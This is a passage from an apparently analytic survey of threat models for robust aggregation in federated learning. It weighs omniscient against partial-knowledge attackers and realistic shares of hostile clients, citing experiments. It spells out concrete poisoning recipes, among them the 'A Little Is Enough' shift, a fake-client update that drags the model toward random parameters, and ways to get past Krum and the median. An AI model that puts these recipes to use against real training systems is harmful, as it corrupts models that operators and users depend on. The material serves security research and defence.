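E is the average over everything random in the round, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors are less than 90° apart. The first condition requires the output to point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. For a model with a single parameter, if g = 1 and sin α = 0.4, the output must average at least 0.6. The second condition limits how often the output can be very large, since a few enormous steps could stop the model from settling.

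This definition contains most of the threat model. Because the B's may be any random vectors, the attacker can choose them knowing everything fixed before the round, including the global model, the aggregation rule and g itself. The B's need not be independent of one another, so the hostile clients can collude. The B's may also depend on the V's, so the attacker can fit its updates to the honest ones.

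In the earlier Krum example, the lowest of the five honest updates was 0.6, and two hostile clients succeeded by sending 0.4. A policy that produces this attack is

B₁ = B₂ = min(V₁, …, V₅) − 0.2

To follow the honest updates in every round, the attacker has to see them first. If the definition required the B's to be independent of the V's, the attacker could send 0.4 every time or draw a number at random, but it could not follow the honest updates. The words "possibly dependent" therefore express the omniscience assumption mathematically. The attacker still cannot wait to see the updates before deciding which clients to control, because the definition fixes the positions of the B's in advance.

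The assumption makes Blanchard and colleagues' proof easier than one might expect. The hard case is when Krum adopts a hostile update. Each honest update has f + 1 others outside its set of nearest neighbours. Since at most f clients are hostile, at least one of those f + 1 is honest, so every neighbour, hostile or not, is at least as close to it as some honest update outside the set. This is true in every round, whatever the attacker saw. Given further conditions on n, f and the noise, they can then limit the damage using only distances between honest updates. They don't have to describe what the attacker knows, which they would have to do if they assumed a less informed attacker.

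### One bound for many attackers

A guarantee against the best-informed attacker also holds against less informed ones. To state this exactly, let a strategy s be a function from what the attacker sees to what it sends, and let H(A, s) be the expected harm, say in points of accuracy, when the server uses the rule A. For a class S of strategies and a probability distribution P over that class, define

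worst-case harm: W(A, S) = max H(A, s), over all s in S

average-case harm: M(A, P) = E[H(A, s)], with s drawn from P

An attacker who sees the honest updates can always ignore them. Every strategy open to a partial-knowledge attacker is therefore also open to an omniscient one, and if a class T includes all of S, then

M(A, P) ≤ W(A, S) ≤ W(A, T)

A proof that no omniscient attacker with f clients can lower the model's accuracy by more than 5 points also holds for every attacker with f clients and only partial knowledge, and for random faults on those clients.

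*Hammer and Anvil* uses this argument for its "nigh-omniscient" attacker, reasoning that a defence that holds against it will withstand weaker and more realistic threats. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* similarly lets its attackers see the honest updates first, to make the attacks as strong as possible. The argument's weakness is that it applies equally to every item of knowledge, so it gives no reason to stop at the honest updates. It could also justify letting the attacker foresee the server's random choices or control the server, and at that point no rule would have any guarantee. García-Márquez and colleagues also appeal to worst-case analysis, but they do not let the attacker know the honest updates.

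The bound may also be loose for attackers who know less. Suppose that in each round the honest updates fall into one of two equally likely patterns. Pushing the model down costs 10 points in the first pattern and 2 in the second, while pushing it up costs 0 and 8. An attacker who picks a direction at random costs the model 5 points on average. One who knows these figures but can't see the pattern always pushes down, for an average of 6. An omniscient attacker pushes down in the first pattern and up in the second, and averages 9. In symbols, with V for the honest updates, b for the attacker's update and h(b, V) for the harm in that round, the better-informed attacker gets the larger of

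max over b of E[h(b, V)] ≤ E[max over b of h(b, V)]

A guarantee of 9 points is correct for all three attackers, but for the first it is almost twice the true figure.

An upper bound on W, the most harm an omniscient attacker can do, also holds for attackers who know less, provided they are no stronger in other ways, because the omniscient attacker could carry out any attack they can. The bound doesn't cover an attacker with more clients, or a backdoor attack if it concerns only overall accuracy. Testing can't establish such a bound. If a rule withstands a handful of omniscient attacks, the largest harm measured is only a lower bound on W, and a less informed but cleverer attack might still do more harm.

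### Attackers choose

Suppose a hundred strategies are available against an aggregation rule. Ninety-nine of them lower accuracy by 1 point and one lowers it by 60. The average loss is (99 × 1 + 60)/100 = 1.59 points, which looks harmless. A tester who tries twenty of the strategies at random has an 80% chance of missing the bad one. An attacker who knows which one it is will use it every time, so the 60-point loss is the relevant measure of the rule's robustness.

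Carlini and colleagues make the same point about testing. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an adversary looking for it may find it. They add that a tester can estimate average-case robustness by averaging a few hundred or a few thousand sampled cases, but can't estimate worst-case robustness this way.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) gives an example from image classification. Distortions such as artificial snow barely affected classifiers when sampled at random, but caused confident errors when an attack optimised them against the classifier. The optimised snow did more damage even though its flakes were fainter than the random ones.

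How much knowledge this argument justifies assuming depends on what the attacker needs to know to identify the 60-point strategy. If that strategy works in every round against a given rule, knowing the rule is enough. Even an attacker who doesn't know the rule could try a new strategy each round and watch the global model, and would find the 60-point strategy after 50.5 rounds on average and 100 at most. But if the attacker must fit the strategy to each round's honest updates, trial and error helps much less, and an attacker who can't see those updates may never cause the full 60 points of damage.

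An operator who prefers the average must also specify the distribution it is taken over. Shannon saw a similar difficulty in his own theory, which needs the probabilities of messages and keys. He wrote that these have a clear meaning for dice and urns, but might be too uncertain to mean anything for an intercepted communication between Martian invaders. Most practical cases lie between the two, and so presumably do forecasts of how people will attack a model. Attackers can also respond to the defence. If an operator adopts a rule because its average is low, attackers who learn of the choice will concentrate on the strategies that counted for little in that average. Shannon compared his own assumption to game theory, in which the opponent finds out one's strategy.

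Carlini and colleagues conclude that there is no justification for testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. In their view, surviving such an attacker is a bare minimum and is little evidence that the defence will withstand later attacks. They had reason to be strict, because most published defences against adversarial examples, they report, soon turned out to have incorrect or incomplete evaluations.

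### When the two measures disagree

A rule that withstands an omniscient attacker also withstands attackers who know less. If the omniscient attacker defeats the rule, though, the damage a partial-knowledge attacker can do may be anything from zero up to the same amount. Breaking a rule with full knowledge therefore refutes a claim of worst-case robustness, but it doesn't show that an attacker without the honest updates could do the same.

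The inference can run in the opposite direction in research on adversarial examples. A common threat model there allows the attacker only tiny changes to an image. Carlini and colleagues say that robustness to such changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that failure against them almost certainly implies failure against realistic ones. This is because real attackers can do more than make tiny changes. An omniscient client, by contrast, is stronger than most real attackers, so a defense that withstands it should withstand them too, though one that fails against it may still stop them.

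The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two rules. Call the rule in the last example A, and let a second rule, B, lose 10 points under every one of the hundred strategies. By the average, A is much better, at 1.59 points against 10. By the worst case, B is better, at 10 against 60. Now suppose that the 60-point strategy requires sight of the honest updates. A partial-knowledge attacker then costs A only 1 point and B 10. If p is the probability that the attacker sees the honest updates, the expected loss under A is

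60p + 1 × (1 − p)

which equals 10 when p = 9/59, or about 15%. If p is lower than that, an operator who chose B for its better worst case should expect to lose more accuracy.

A defender of the worst-case assumption would reply that nobody knows p, and that it may rise once attackers discover how much knowing the honest updates helps them. This argument is strong if a loss of 60 points would be intolerable, but weaker if the operator would notice the drop and could go back to an earlier model.

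The comparison so far assumes an attack, but robust rules may also lose accuracy when there is none. Carlini and colleagues accept that any such loss may be unacceptable if an attack is very unlikely and the errors it would cause do little harm. Their checklist also asks that a defence justified on security grounds have a threat model that realistically describes some adversary. They say a test of a spam filter whose model the attacker can't access should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system.

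### Random faults

Average-case analysis is best suited to failures that nobody directs. Lamport and colleagues separate these from directed failures when they discuss how a processor can sign its messages so that a faulty one can't forge them. Against random malfunction, they propose a simple signature. To sign a message M, which is a number, the processor multiplies it by a secret odd number K and takes the remainder on division by P, a power of two. A faulty processor that produces a signature at random has about a 1/P chance of being right, which is about one in four billion if P is 2³².

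The same signature does not stop an intelligent forger. If P = 16 and K = 5, the message 3 has the signature 15. A forger who has seen this pair looks for a number that, when multiplied by 3 and divided by 16, leaves a remainder of 1. That number is 11, since 33 = 2 × 16 + 1. The forger then multiplies 15 by 11 to get 165 and divides by 16, which leaves a remainder of 5, the key. A larger P makes a lucky guess less likely but barely slows this calculation. Lamport and colleagues turn to cryptography for faults guided by what they call a malicious intelligence.

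Clients in distributed learning can also fail without an attacker. The causes of Byzantine failures that Blanchard and colleagues list include stalled processes and biases in how the data samples are distributed. A stall does not depend on knowledge of the other clients' updates, and the operator can estimate from its records how often machines stall. If an operator expects only failures like these, assuming that the failing clients know the honest updates does not make the test more realistic, and the average harm over the recorded faults is more useful than the worst case.

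Even so, an operator may want worst-case analysis for random faults if a single rare failure would be disastrous. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason for adversarial testing in its own right, because if a powerful adversary can't make a system misbehave, chance probably won't either. Lamport and colleagues concede that their algorithms need a lot of time and many messages, and that designers can reduce this overhead only by assuming something about the type of failure, for example that a computer may stop responding but will never give a wrong answer. They argue that designers can't make such assumptions when a system needs extremely high reliability, and must accept the full overhead.

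## The case for assumptions fitted to deployed systems

Some researchers think that worst-case analysis has misled the study of federated learning. They argue that if no real attacker can see as much or control as many clients as the tests assume, the tests overstate the danger, and researchers spend their time on elaborate defences that operators don't need. Shejwalkar and colleagues set out this view in 2021. They argued that worst-case analysis is why papers on untargeted attacks rarely test production conditions, and that those papers' conclusions don't apply to production systems. Chen, Zhao and colleagues agree in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), and warn operators not to read a published attack's success rate as their own risk.

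A similar argument is common in other areas of machine-learning security. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the slogan of Apruzzese and colleagues that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detection, because outsiders can't inspect the deployed model and the system isn't built to answer their queries. This reason doesn't apply to federated learning, where the server sends the model to every client it picks and asks for an update in return. An objection there has to concern the honest clients' updates, the number of hostile clients and how often the server picks them.

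### Access to the honest updates

Chen and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. An attacker with restricted access has only partial knowledge, while one with exterior access also has the benign clients' updates, which some untargeted attacks need. They consider restricted access realistic, but not exterior access. In their framework, hostile clients use one another's past updates instead of the benign ones.

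They object to assuming exterior access because the attacker may not have time to use it. A round lasts a fixed period, and the server leaves out clients that are too slow. An attacker who fits its update to the honest ones must wait for the slowest of them, then compute and upload its own before the round closes. If the last honest update arrives ten seconds before the end, the attacker has only those ten seconds to compute and send what may be millions of numbers.

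This is a good argument against an attacker who needs every honest update, but an attacker can also act before all of them arrive. In the earlier example under the plain mean, nine honest updates had a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker who has seen seven of them can use the average of those seven to estimate the other two, and will typically miss its target by about 0.03. Missing two updates would matter more against Krum, where the attacker needs to know where individual updates lie. The deadline matters only if the attacker can read other clients' uploads, and if the links are encrypted, reading them is the greater obstacle.

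Neither objection is to the attacker knowing the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues let their attacker know the rule, and on Kerckhoffs's principle they also reveal the length threshold of one defence. They withhold the honest clients' data because they think no attacker could get every client's data in a production system. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which proposes an attack, similarly treats observing the global model as realistic, but not using other clients' data or updates. So people who want realistic assumptions can still accept the argument against relying on secret designs.

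### The number of hostile clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues object even more strongly to the assumed share of hostile clients. They found that earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed shares of 20% to 50%. They put the realistic maximum at about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which is harder to carry out. These estimates come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from measurements of attacks.

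Their main example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones. It could buy phones for about $25 each and modify them, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by compromising a popular app. Buying 250 million phones would cost about $6.25 billion, while buying 100,000, or 0.01% of clients, would cost about $2.5 million.

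The attacker would also have to evade Android's defences and pay skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could use the same access to steal passwords, commit bank fraud or deploy ransomware. This argument is sensible for criminals who want money, but it applies less to someone, such as a competitor, who wants to damage a particular model.

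### How often the server picks them

Even an attacker with many phones can act only when the server picks one of them. Chen and colleagues criticise papers that assume a fixed number of hostile clients in every round, and use two calculations to show how unrealistic this is. Both assume a system with 100 clients, where the server picks ten at random each round.

In one calculation by Chen and colleagues, the attacker wants a 99% chance that at least four of the ten clients the server draws are hostile. The attacker must control at least 69 of the 100 clients to achieve this, not 71 as they say. Their figure would be right if the server could draw the same client twice. When it draws ten different clients, 69 hostile ones give a probability of 99.1% and 68 give 98.9%.

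The error is small, but the requirement is questionable. One hostile client is enough against the plain mean. Against Krum, Blanchard and colleagues' proof allows at most three hostile clients out of ten, but the attacker doesn't need to have four picked in nearly every round. With 20 hostile clients in the system, at least four are picked in about 11% of rounds. Colluding clients can recognise such a round by counting how many of them the server has picked, and behave well the rest of the time.

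Chen and colleagues also calculate the probability of an attack that lasts five consecutive rounds. They give it as 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call such an attack almost impossible. But that is the probability that the server picks one particular client in each of five given rounds. An attacker with several clients needs the server to pick any one of them in each round. With 20 hostile clients, the server picks at least one in 90.5% of rounds, so the probability for five rounds is 0.905⁵, or about 61%.

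| Hostile clients among 100 | At least one in a given round | At least four in a given round | At least one in each of five given rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% | 61% |
| 69 | over 99.99% | 99% | over 99.99% |

Chen and colleagues consider 1% to 10% hostile clients realistic. At 10%, four or more hostile clients are selected in about one round in 120, or 16 times in a training run of 2,000 rounds. Random selection therefore makes attacks much weaker than fixed participation does, as they say, but still possible. Whether 16 scattered rounds do lasting harm depends on how quickly the honest rounds between them repair the damage.

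In a very large population, where a fraction M of the clients is hostile and the server picks n of them, the probability that a round includes at least one hostile client is

1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

If 0.01% of all clients are hostile and each round samples 50 clients, the chance that a round includes at least one hostile client is 0.5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that production systems may sample up to 5,000 clients per round, which raises the chance to 39%. Larger rounds hurt the plain mean, since one hostile client can ruin a round. They usually help the median or trimmed mean, because the hostile share of each round stays close to the tiny share in the population, which makes a hostile majority practically impossible.

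### Tests with few hostile clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their estimates on three datasets. They divided handwritten characters (FEMNIST) among 34,000 simulated clients, small photographs (CIFAR10) among 1,000 and shopping records (Purchase) among 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round. When 0.01% of clients carried out model poisoning against the plain mean, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase. They report two different losses for FEMNIST, 10 points in the introduction and about 2 points in the results. They conclude that the plain mean is highly robust in production, contrary to the common belief that a single hostile client can stop it from converging.

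That conclusion goes further than the results support. The paper says elsewhere that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a commercial service, and the drop on Purchase is larger. It also scores each run by the highest accuracy the model reached, so a model that learned well for 400 rounds and then collapsed would count as almost unharmed. That is reasonable only if the operator notices the collapse and has kept an earlier copy.

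The number of clients per round matters most. With 50 clients per round and a hostile share of 0.01%, only one round in 200 includes a hostile client. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that under the plain mean, model poisoning stops further learning as soon as the server picks a single hostile client, and that the attack gets stronger as n grows. With 5,000 clients per round, about two rounds in five would include a hostile client, and the mean would probably do much worse than it did in the tests.

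Their evidence for robust rules is stronger. With the shares of hostile clients they consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 point on any of the three datasets when the server used MultiKrum, the trimmed mean or norm-bounding. Norm-bounding shortens every update that exceeds a set length and then takes the plain average, so it needs much less computation than Krum, which compares every pair of updates. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% hostile clients, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected and norm-bounding lost less than 5 points. They take this as evidence that production systems need only simple defences that require little computation, and question the need for more sophisticated rules.

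These tests gave the attackers far fewer clients than in earlier work and also hid the honest updates from them, so we can't tell from the results which restriction protected the model. The small number of hostile clients probably mattered more. If a single hostile client appears among 50 clients in one round out of 200, even an omniscient attacker has little chance of doing harm when the server aggregates updates with a median.

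### Chen and colleagues' experiments

Chen and colleagues built a test framework called TFLlib, in which the server draws ten of 100 clients each round. They used six datasets covering images, text and tables, and trained for 2,000 rounds on the image datasets and 500 on the others. They varied the share of hostile clients from 1% to 10%. The server used Federated Averaging with no robust defence, because most platforms work this way.

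Chen and colleagues compared an "ideal" setting with a "practical" one. In the ideal setting, clients hold similar data and have equally capable devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, all three vary, so some clients train less and some uploads fail. The FEMNIST dataset is an exception because it keeps its natural division between clients even in the ideal setting. They measured a backdoor's success over the last tenth of training instead of only in the final round. They also measured how much that success fluctuated and how well the model still did its ordinary task.

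In the ideal setting, several backdoor attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the dataset and the attack. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase that targets rare inputs remained effective at every share of hostile clients, while three others did much worse. On Purchase100, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients did very well at one share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed there too, so an operator would probably have noticed. Several attacks still succeeded on CIFAR10 and on both text datasets. Chen and colleagues graph the success rates but give almost no exact values, so the size of the gaps is hard to judge.

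Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk, though backdoors remain a real threat. Their experiments support this for differences between clients, but do not measure how much an attacker loses without exterior access, because the two settings, as they define them, differ in data, devices and connections, not in what the attacker knows. They say exterior access matters for untargeted attacks, which TFLlib includes, but they left those results out of the paper as incomplete. Their case against assuming exterior access therefore rests on the argument about deadlines.

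They also rule out scaled-up updates, arguing that scaling damages the model's ordinary accuracy and so exposes the attacker. But model replacement depends on scaling, so its poor results on Texas100 and Purchase100 may be due as much to this restriction as to the practical setting.

The experiments show that an unprotected system may be safer than idealised tests suggest, but they provide little evidence about robust rules, because an attack that fails against the plain mean may still succeed against Krum. With ten clients holding equal amounts of data, the mean gives an unscaled hostile update a weight of one tenth, whereas Krum gives it either all the weight or none. Differences between honest clients can also help the attacker, because they scatter the honest updates and make a hostile one harder to spot.

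### What operators use

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three list a robust aggregation rule. IBM's platform lists Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic simulator Flower list Krum and Bulyan, a related rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that the applications in use, such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, all relied on plain averaging.

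This could mean that operators consider the risk low, but Chen and colleagues offer other reasons, including the heavy computation that robust rules require and the difficulty of implementing them. A list of features is only indirect evidence about deployment. Six of the 14 platforms are simulators for research, and operators using the other eight may never switch on a built-in robust rule or may have added their own.

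If most deployed systems use the plain mean, the dispute about omniscient attackers matters less for them. Seeing the exact honest updates adds little to an attack on the mean, as the earlier examples showed, but whether the attacker has a client picked matters a great deal. Knowledge of the honest updates becomes important when an operator adopts a rule such as Krum, and tests of robust aggregation are meant to inform that decision.

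### Evidence from deployment

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker poisoning a deployed federated system. In *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues promise examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles, drawn from documented incidents, academic research or industry reports, but their abstract doesn't name an incident. The attacks described so far were all in experiments or worked examples.

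The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none has occurred if attacks are unlikely to become public. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack could go unnoticed for a long time, because an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. Suppose the initial estimate is a 50% chance that someone has attacked such a system. Hearing of no attack lowers that chance to about 9% if an attack would become public 90% of the time, but only to about 47% if it would become public 10% of the time. Operators may also keep quiet about attacks they discover.

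Without a record of attacks on deployed systems, people who assume omniscient attackers can't cite a real example of one, and people who estimate that a realistic share of hostile participants is 0.01% can't check that estimate.

### Phones, fake accounts and banks

Defenders of stronger assumptions can reply that a figure that suits Gboard may not suit a new app with 10,000 users. A fifth of that app's clients is 2,000 phones, which would cost $50,000 at $25 each. Attackers also may not need to buy phones. *XFED* (2026) accepts that the cost of running a botnet makes collusion impractical, but cites real cases of silent malware as a way to reach a significant share of clients. If attackers compromised a widely used app, the hostile share could quickly rise from almost nothing to several per cent.

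Fake clients cost an attacker even less, because one computer can run many fake phones. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, divide earlier research into studies that assume an attacker controls real devices making up less than 1% of clients and studies that assume fakes make up more than 10%. They agree that Gboard and Siri are well protected against fakes. But apps built on third-party code may not be, and a model trained on a social network's users could include many fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, however, that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it adopts federated learning.

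Fake clients have no real data, so their owner knows less about what honest clients will send. One attack that Mozaffari and colleagues describe needs only the global model. The attacker picks a model with random parameters θ′, subtracts the current global model w and has every fake client send

λ(θ′ − w)

where λ is a large number. In each round this pulls the global model toward one that does little better than guessing. Mozaffari and colleagues also propose an attacker who compromises a few real devices and uses their data to train a generator of synthetic examples for the fakes. This attacker has many clients and a fair idea of the honest updates, without having to intercept any.

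Systems shared by institutions differ even more from Gboard. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of deployment. In cross-device learning, the server picks a small fraction of thousands to billions of phones or similar devices. In cross-silo learning, up to about 100 organisations such as banks or hospitals take part, and the server uses all of them every round.

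Selecting clients at random does not help protect a cross-silo system. If one bank out of 20 is hostile, 5% of the updates are hostile in every round. Even in a system with 100 members, a single hostile member is 1% of the total, so a hostile share of 0.01% is impossible. Since these clients do not drop out, the server can wait for all of them, which would give an attacker who could read the other members' updates more time to use them.

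Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning impractical in cross-silo systems, because the members are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software, and an intruder would have to stay inside a bank's systems for a long time instead of stealing data and leaving. They did not test this claim. They tested only data poisoning by customers of the member organisations, which had no effect even under the plain mean. Their argument is reasonable for outside intruders, but it relies on the members' honesty, and members may be competitors. They accept that a strong enough financial incentive could lead members to break the contract.

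Many earlier tests match neither kind of system. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, these tests typically used 50 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round, as in a group of banks, but made 20% to 50% of them hostile. In a group of 50 banks, this would mean at least ten hostile members. Even Khan and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2021 critique, set the hostile share at 20% by default, so that others could compare their results with earlier work, and usually let the attacker see every honest gradient.

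## How much an attacker gains from knowing more

Most critics of the omniscient attacker accept that attackers know the global model and the aggregation rule, but doubt that they can see the honest clients' updates. This matters for testing only if seeing the updates lets an attacker do much more harm. Researchers have been measuring the difference in harm since 2019, and it varies widely with the rule and the data.

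### How honest updates could reach an attacker

The server sends the global model to every client it picks, so it can't keep the model from a hostile client it has picked. The aggregation rule stays on the server, but Fang and colleagues (2019) point out that an operator may publish it to make people trust the system. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), note that an operator may instead conceal the rule or its settings to protect a proprietary model. Honest updates travel only from each client to the server, so an attacker has to intercept or estimate them.

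In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) assume that their best-informed attacker intercepts clients' updates on the way to the server. Ordinary encryption between client and server prevents this unless the attacker breaks into one of the two. The server can still use any aggregation rule, because it decrypts the updates before combining them.

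Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server too. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on 40, the server receives 43 and −35. Neither number reveals an update, but they add up to 8, the correct total. The total is enough for the plain mean, the one rule under which attackers gain little from seeing honest updates anyway. Krum and the median compare individual updates, so an operator who wants both secrecy and a robust rule needs heavier cryptography, like the computation on encrypted shares in Choi and colleagues' system.

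Clients can also add random noise before they send anything. Under local differential privacy, a client applies a random procedure M to its data x and sends the result y. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one example, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

A smaller ε requires more noise, which protects the training data but doesn't hinder an attacker who intercepts the reports, because the server combines those same noisy reports. An attacker who has to estimate the reports is worse off, since it can't predict the noise.

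*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) instead controls when clients see one another's updates. The system has no server. Each client publishes a hash of its update, a short code that commits the client to the update without revealing it. Once all the hashes are in, the client sends the update to four to six other clients, who check it against the hash and compare it with the other updates they hold. A hostile client must therefore choose its update before it sees any honest update from that round, and afterwards it sees only a few.

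Colluding clients can still pool what they see and use it in the next round. The main experiments had 20 clients, four of them hostile. If the system assigned five checkers to each client at random, the four would together see about three quarters of the honest updates. Each client also publishes its hash with four numbers that give the size of its update in each part of the neural network. A hostile client that publishes last could probably read the others' numbers first and choose a size that passes the system's size test, but it would still have to guess the direction.

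Abed and colleagues gave the attacker every honest update in their tests of three attacks, which they call "a deliberate concession". When clients held dissimilar data, the system they tested rejected 93% of updates with added random noise and 91% of updates with reversed signs. Neither of those methods requires knowledge of other clients. The system rejected far fewer updates from the three attacks that used the honest updates: 7.5% from Fang and colleagues' attack, 5% from Min-Max and none from Little Is Enough.

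The informed attacks were hard to detect but did little damage. With no defence, they lowered accuracy from 77.6% by at most about 2 points, while reversing the signs lowered it by almost 10. Under the median, the strongest informed attack lowered accuracy by 7.3 points and reversing the signs lowered it by 8. These results don't show how much the system's secrecy helps, because the tests did not include the same three attacks without knowledge of the honest updates. Secrecy may not help much against Little Is Enough, which doesn't need that knowledge.

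### Estimating from the attacker's own clients

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, designed their attack for someone who sees only the data on the hostile clients. They assumed that all the clients' data come from the same source, as when a data centre splits one dataset at random among many machines. The hostile clients' honest updates are then as good a sample as anyone else's. These clients train normally, compare results and calculate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of each parameter j. Then they all send

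μⱼ + zσⱼ

for every parameter. They don't need to know which way an honest update would move the parameter, which is hard to guess when gradients are small.

The choice of z limits the shift. To control the median, the hostile clients need enough honest ones to lie even further out, so that together they form a majority. With n clients and f hostile ones, the number of honest clients they need is

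s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

Baruch and colleagues choose the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With 50 clients and 24 hostile ones, s is 2, the right-hand side is 0.96 and z is 1.75. (The formula is a little generous, because only the 26 honest clients can lie further out.)

The experiments used a z well above this limit. With 12 hostile clients out of 51, the formula gives about 0.6, but the attackers used 1.5. At that value they could no longer expect to control the median, but the attack still lowered accuracy under every defence tested. Its success therefore doesn't depend on calculating z exactly.

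On CIFAR10, with a fifth of clients hostile and a shift of one standard deviation, the model lost 66% of its original accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under the plain mean. With 5% of clients hostile, it still lost a third of its accuracy under Krum. Baruch and colleagues did not run an omniscient version of the attack for comparison.

Their attackers' estimates were rough. The average of 12 hostile clients' honest updates typically differs from the average of the 39 honest clients' updates by

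√(1/12 + 1/39) ≈ 0.33

standard deviations per parameter. In the earlier one-parameter example, a small error could decide whether Krum fell for the attack. Real models have many more parameters, and this gives the attacker much more room.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates vary independently by 0.001 in each. A typical honest update is then 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1 away from the true mean, and two honest updates are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Ten hostile clients who average their own honest updates will miss the true mean by about 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. If they then shift by 0.5 in a harmful direction, their update will typically be

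√(1 + 0.1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.16

away from each honest one. That is closer than honest updates are to one another, so Krum tends to prefer it. Knowing the exact mean would only reduce the distance to 1.12.

Abed and colleagues observed a similar effect when they used cosine similarity to compare updates with the typical direction of the other clients' updates. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Updates from the Little Is Enough attack averaged 0.69, and honest updates averaged 0.23. An average has less random noise than any single update, so an attacker who starts from an average can add a harmful change and still look more typical than an honest client.

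### Full against partial knowledge

Fang and colleagues compared the two kinds of attacker in 2019. They used 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, and every client took part in every round. The full-knowledge attacker saw all the honest updates, while the partial-knowledge attacker had only its own 20 clients and substituted the updates they would have sent if honest for the ones it couldn't see.

Both attackers tried to push each parameter opposite to the way it would otherwise have moved. Against Krum, the partial-knowledge attacker looked for the largest push that Krum would still select when run on only the stand-ins and the hostile updates. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker guessed that honest values lay within three or four standard deviations of the mean, and sent values at the edge of that range. In a test with the trimmed mean, it guessed the direction of movement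 correctly for 76% of parameters, and for 72% with half as many clients.

The table gives the model's error rate, in per cent, with no attack, with partial knowledge and with full knowledge.

| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | 14 / 72 / 80 | 12 / 23 / 52 | 13 / 19 / 29 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
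| Pictures of clothing | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
| Images of tumour tissue | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Breast cancer records | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

In the median case of these 15, an attacker with partial knowledge increased the error by 88% as much as one with full knowledge. Under Krum, this figure never fell below about 85%. The gap was largest under the trimmed mean with logistic regression, where the figure was 28%.

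The gap also depends on how the operator chooses the final model. When Fang and colleagues kept the model with the lowest test error, an attacker with partial knowledge raised the median's error on digits to only 11%, compared with 28% when they kept the last one. An attacker with full knowledge still raised it to 32%. An operator who keeps the best model may therefore be much safer from an attacker with partial knowledge than from one with full knowledge.

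Fang and colleagues said that full knowledge applies only to a limited extent in practice, and used it to estimate an upper bound on the threat. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) calls the full-knowledge assumption "strong and impractical", and reuses both versions of the attack on models that rank search results.

Fang and colleagues also tested partial-knowledge attackers who prepared for the wrong aggregation rule, in experiments with logistic regression on digits. An attack built for Krum raised the error under Krum from 14% to 70%, but only from 12% to 15% under the trimmed mean. The attack built for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. It raised the error under the median from 13% to 20%, because Fang and colleagues use the same attack for the median and the trimmed mean. Preparing for the wrong rule could therefore weaken an attack far more than not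 seeing the honest updates usually did.

### Separating the rule from the updates

*XFED* sorts attacks by whether they use knowledge of the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied both whether the attacker knew the rule and whether it saw the honest updates, and tested all four combinations. An attacker that didn't see the honest updates used updates calculated from ordinary data on its own devices. An attacker that didn't know the rule kept its updates close to the cluster of honest ones, since most robust rules reject outliers.

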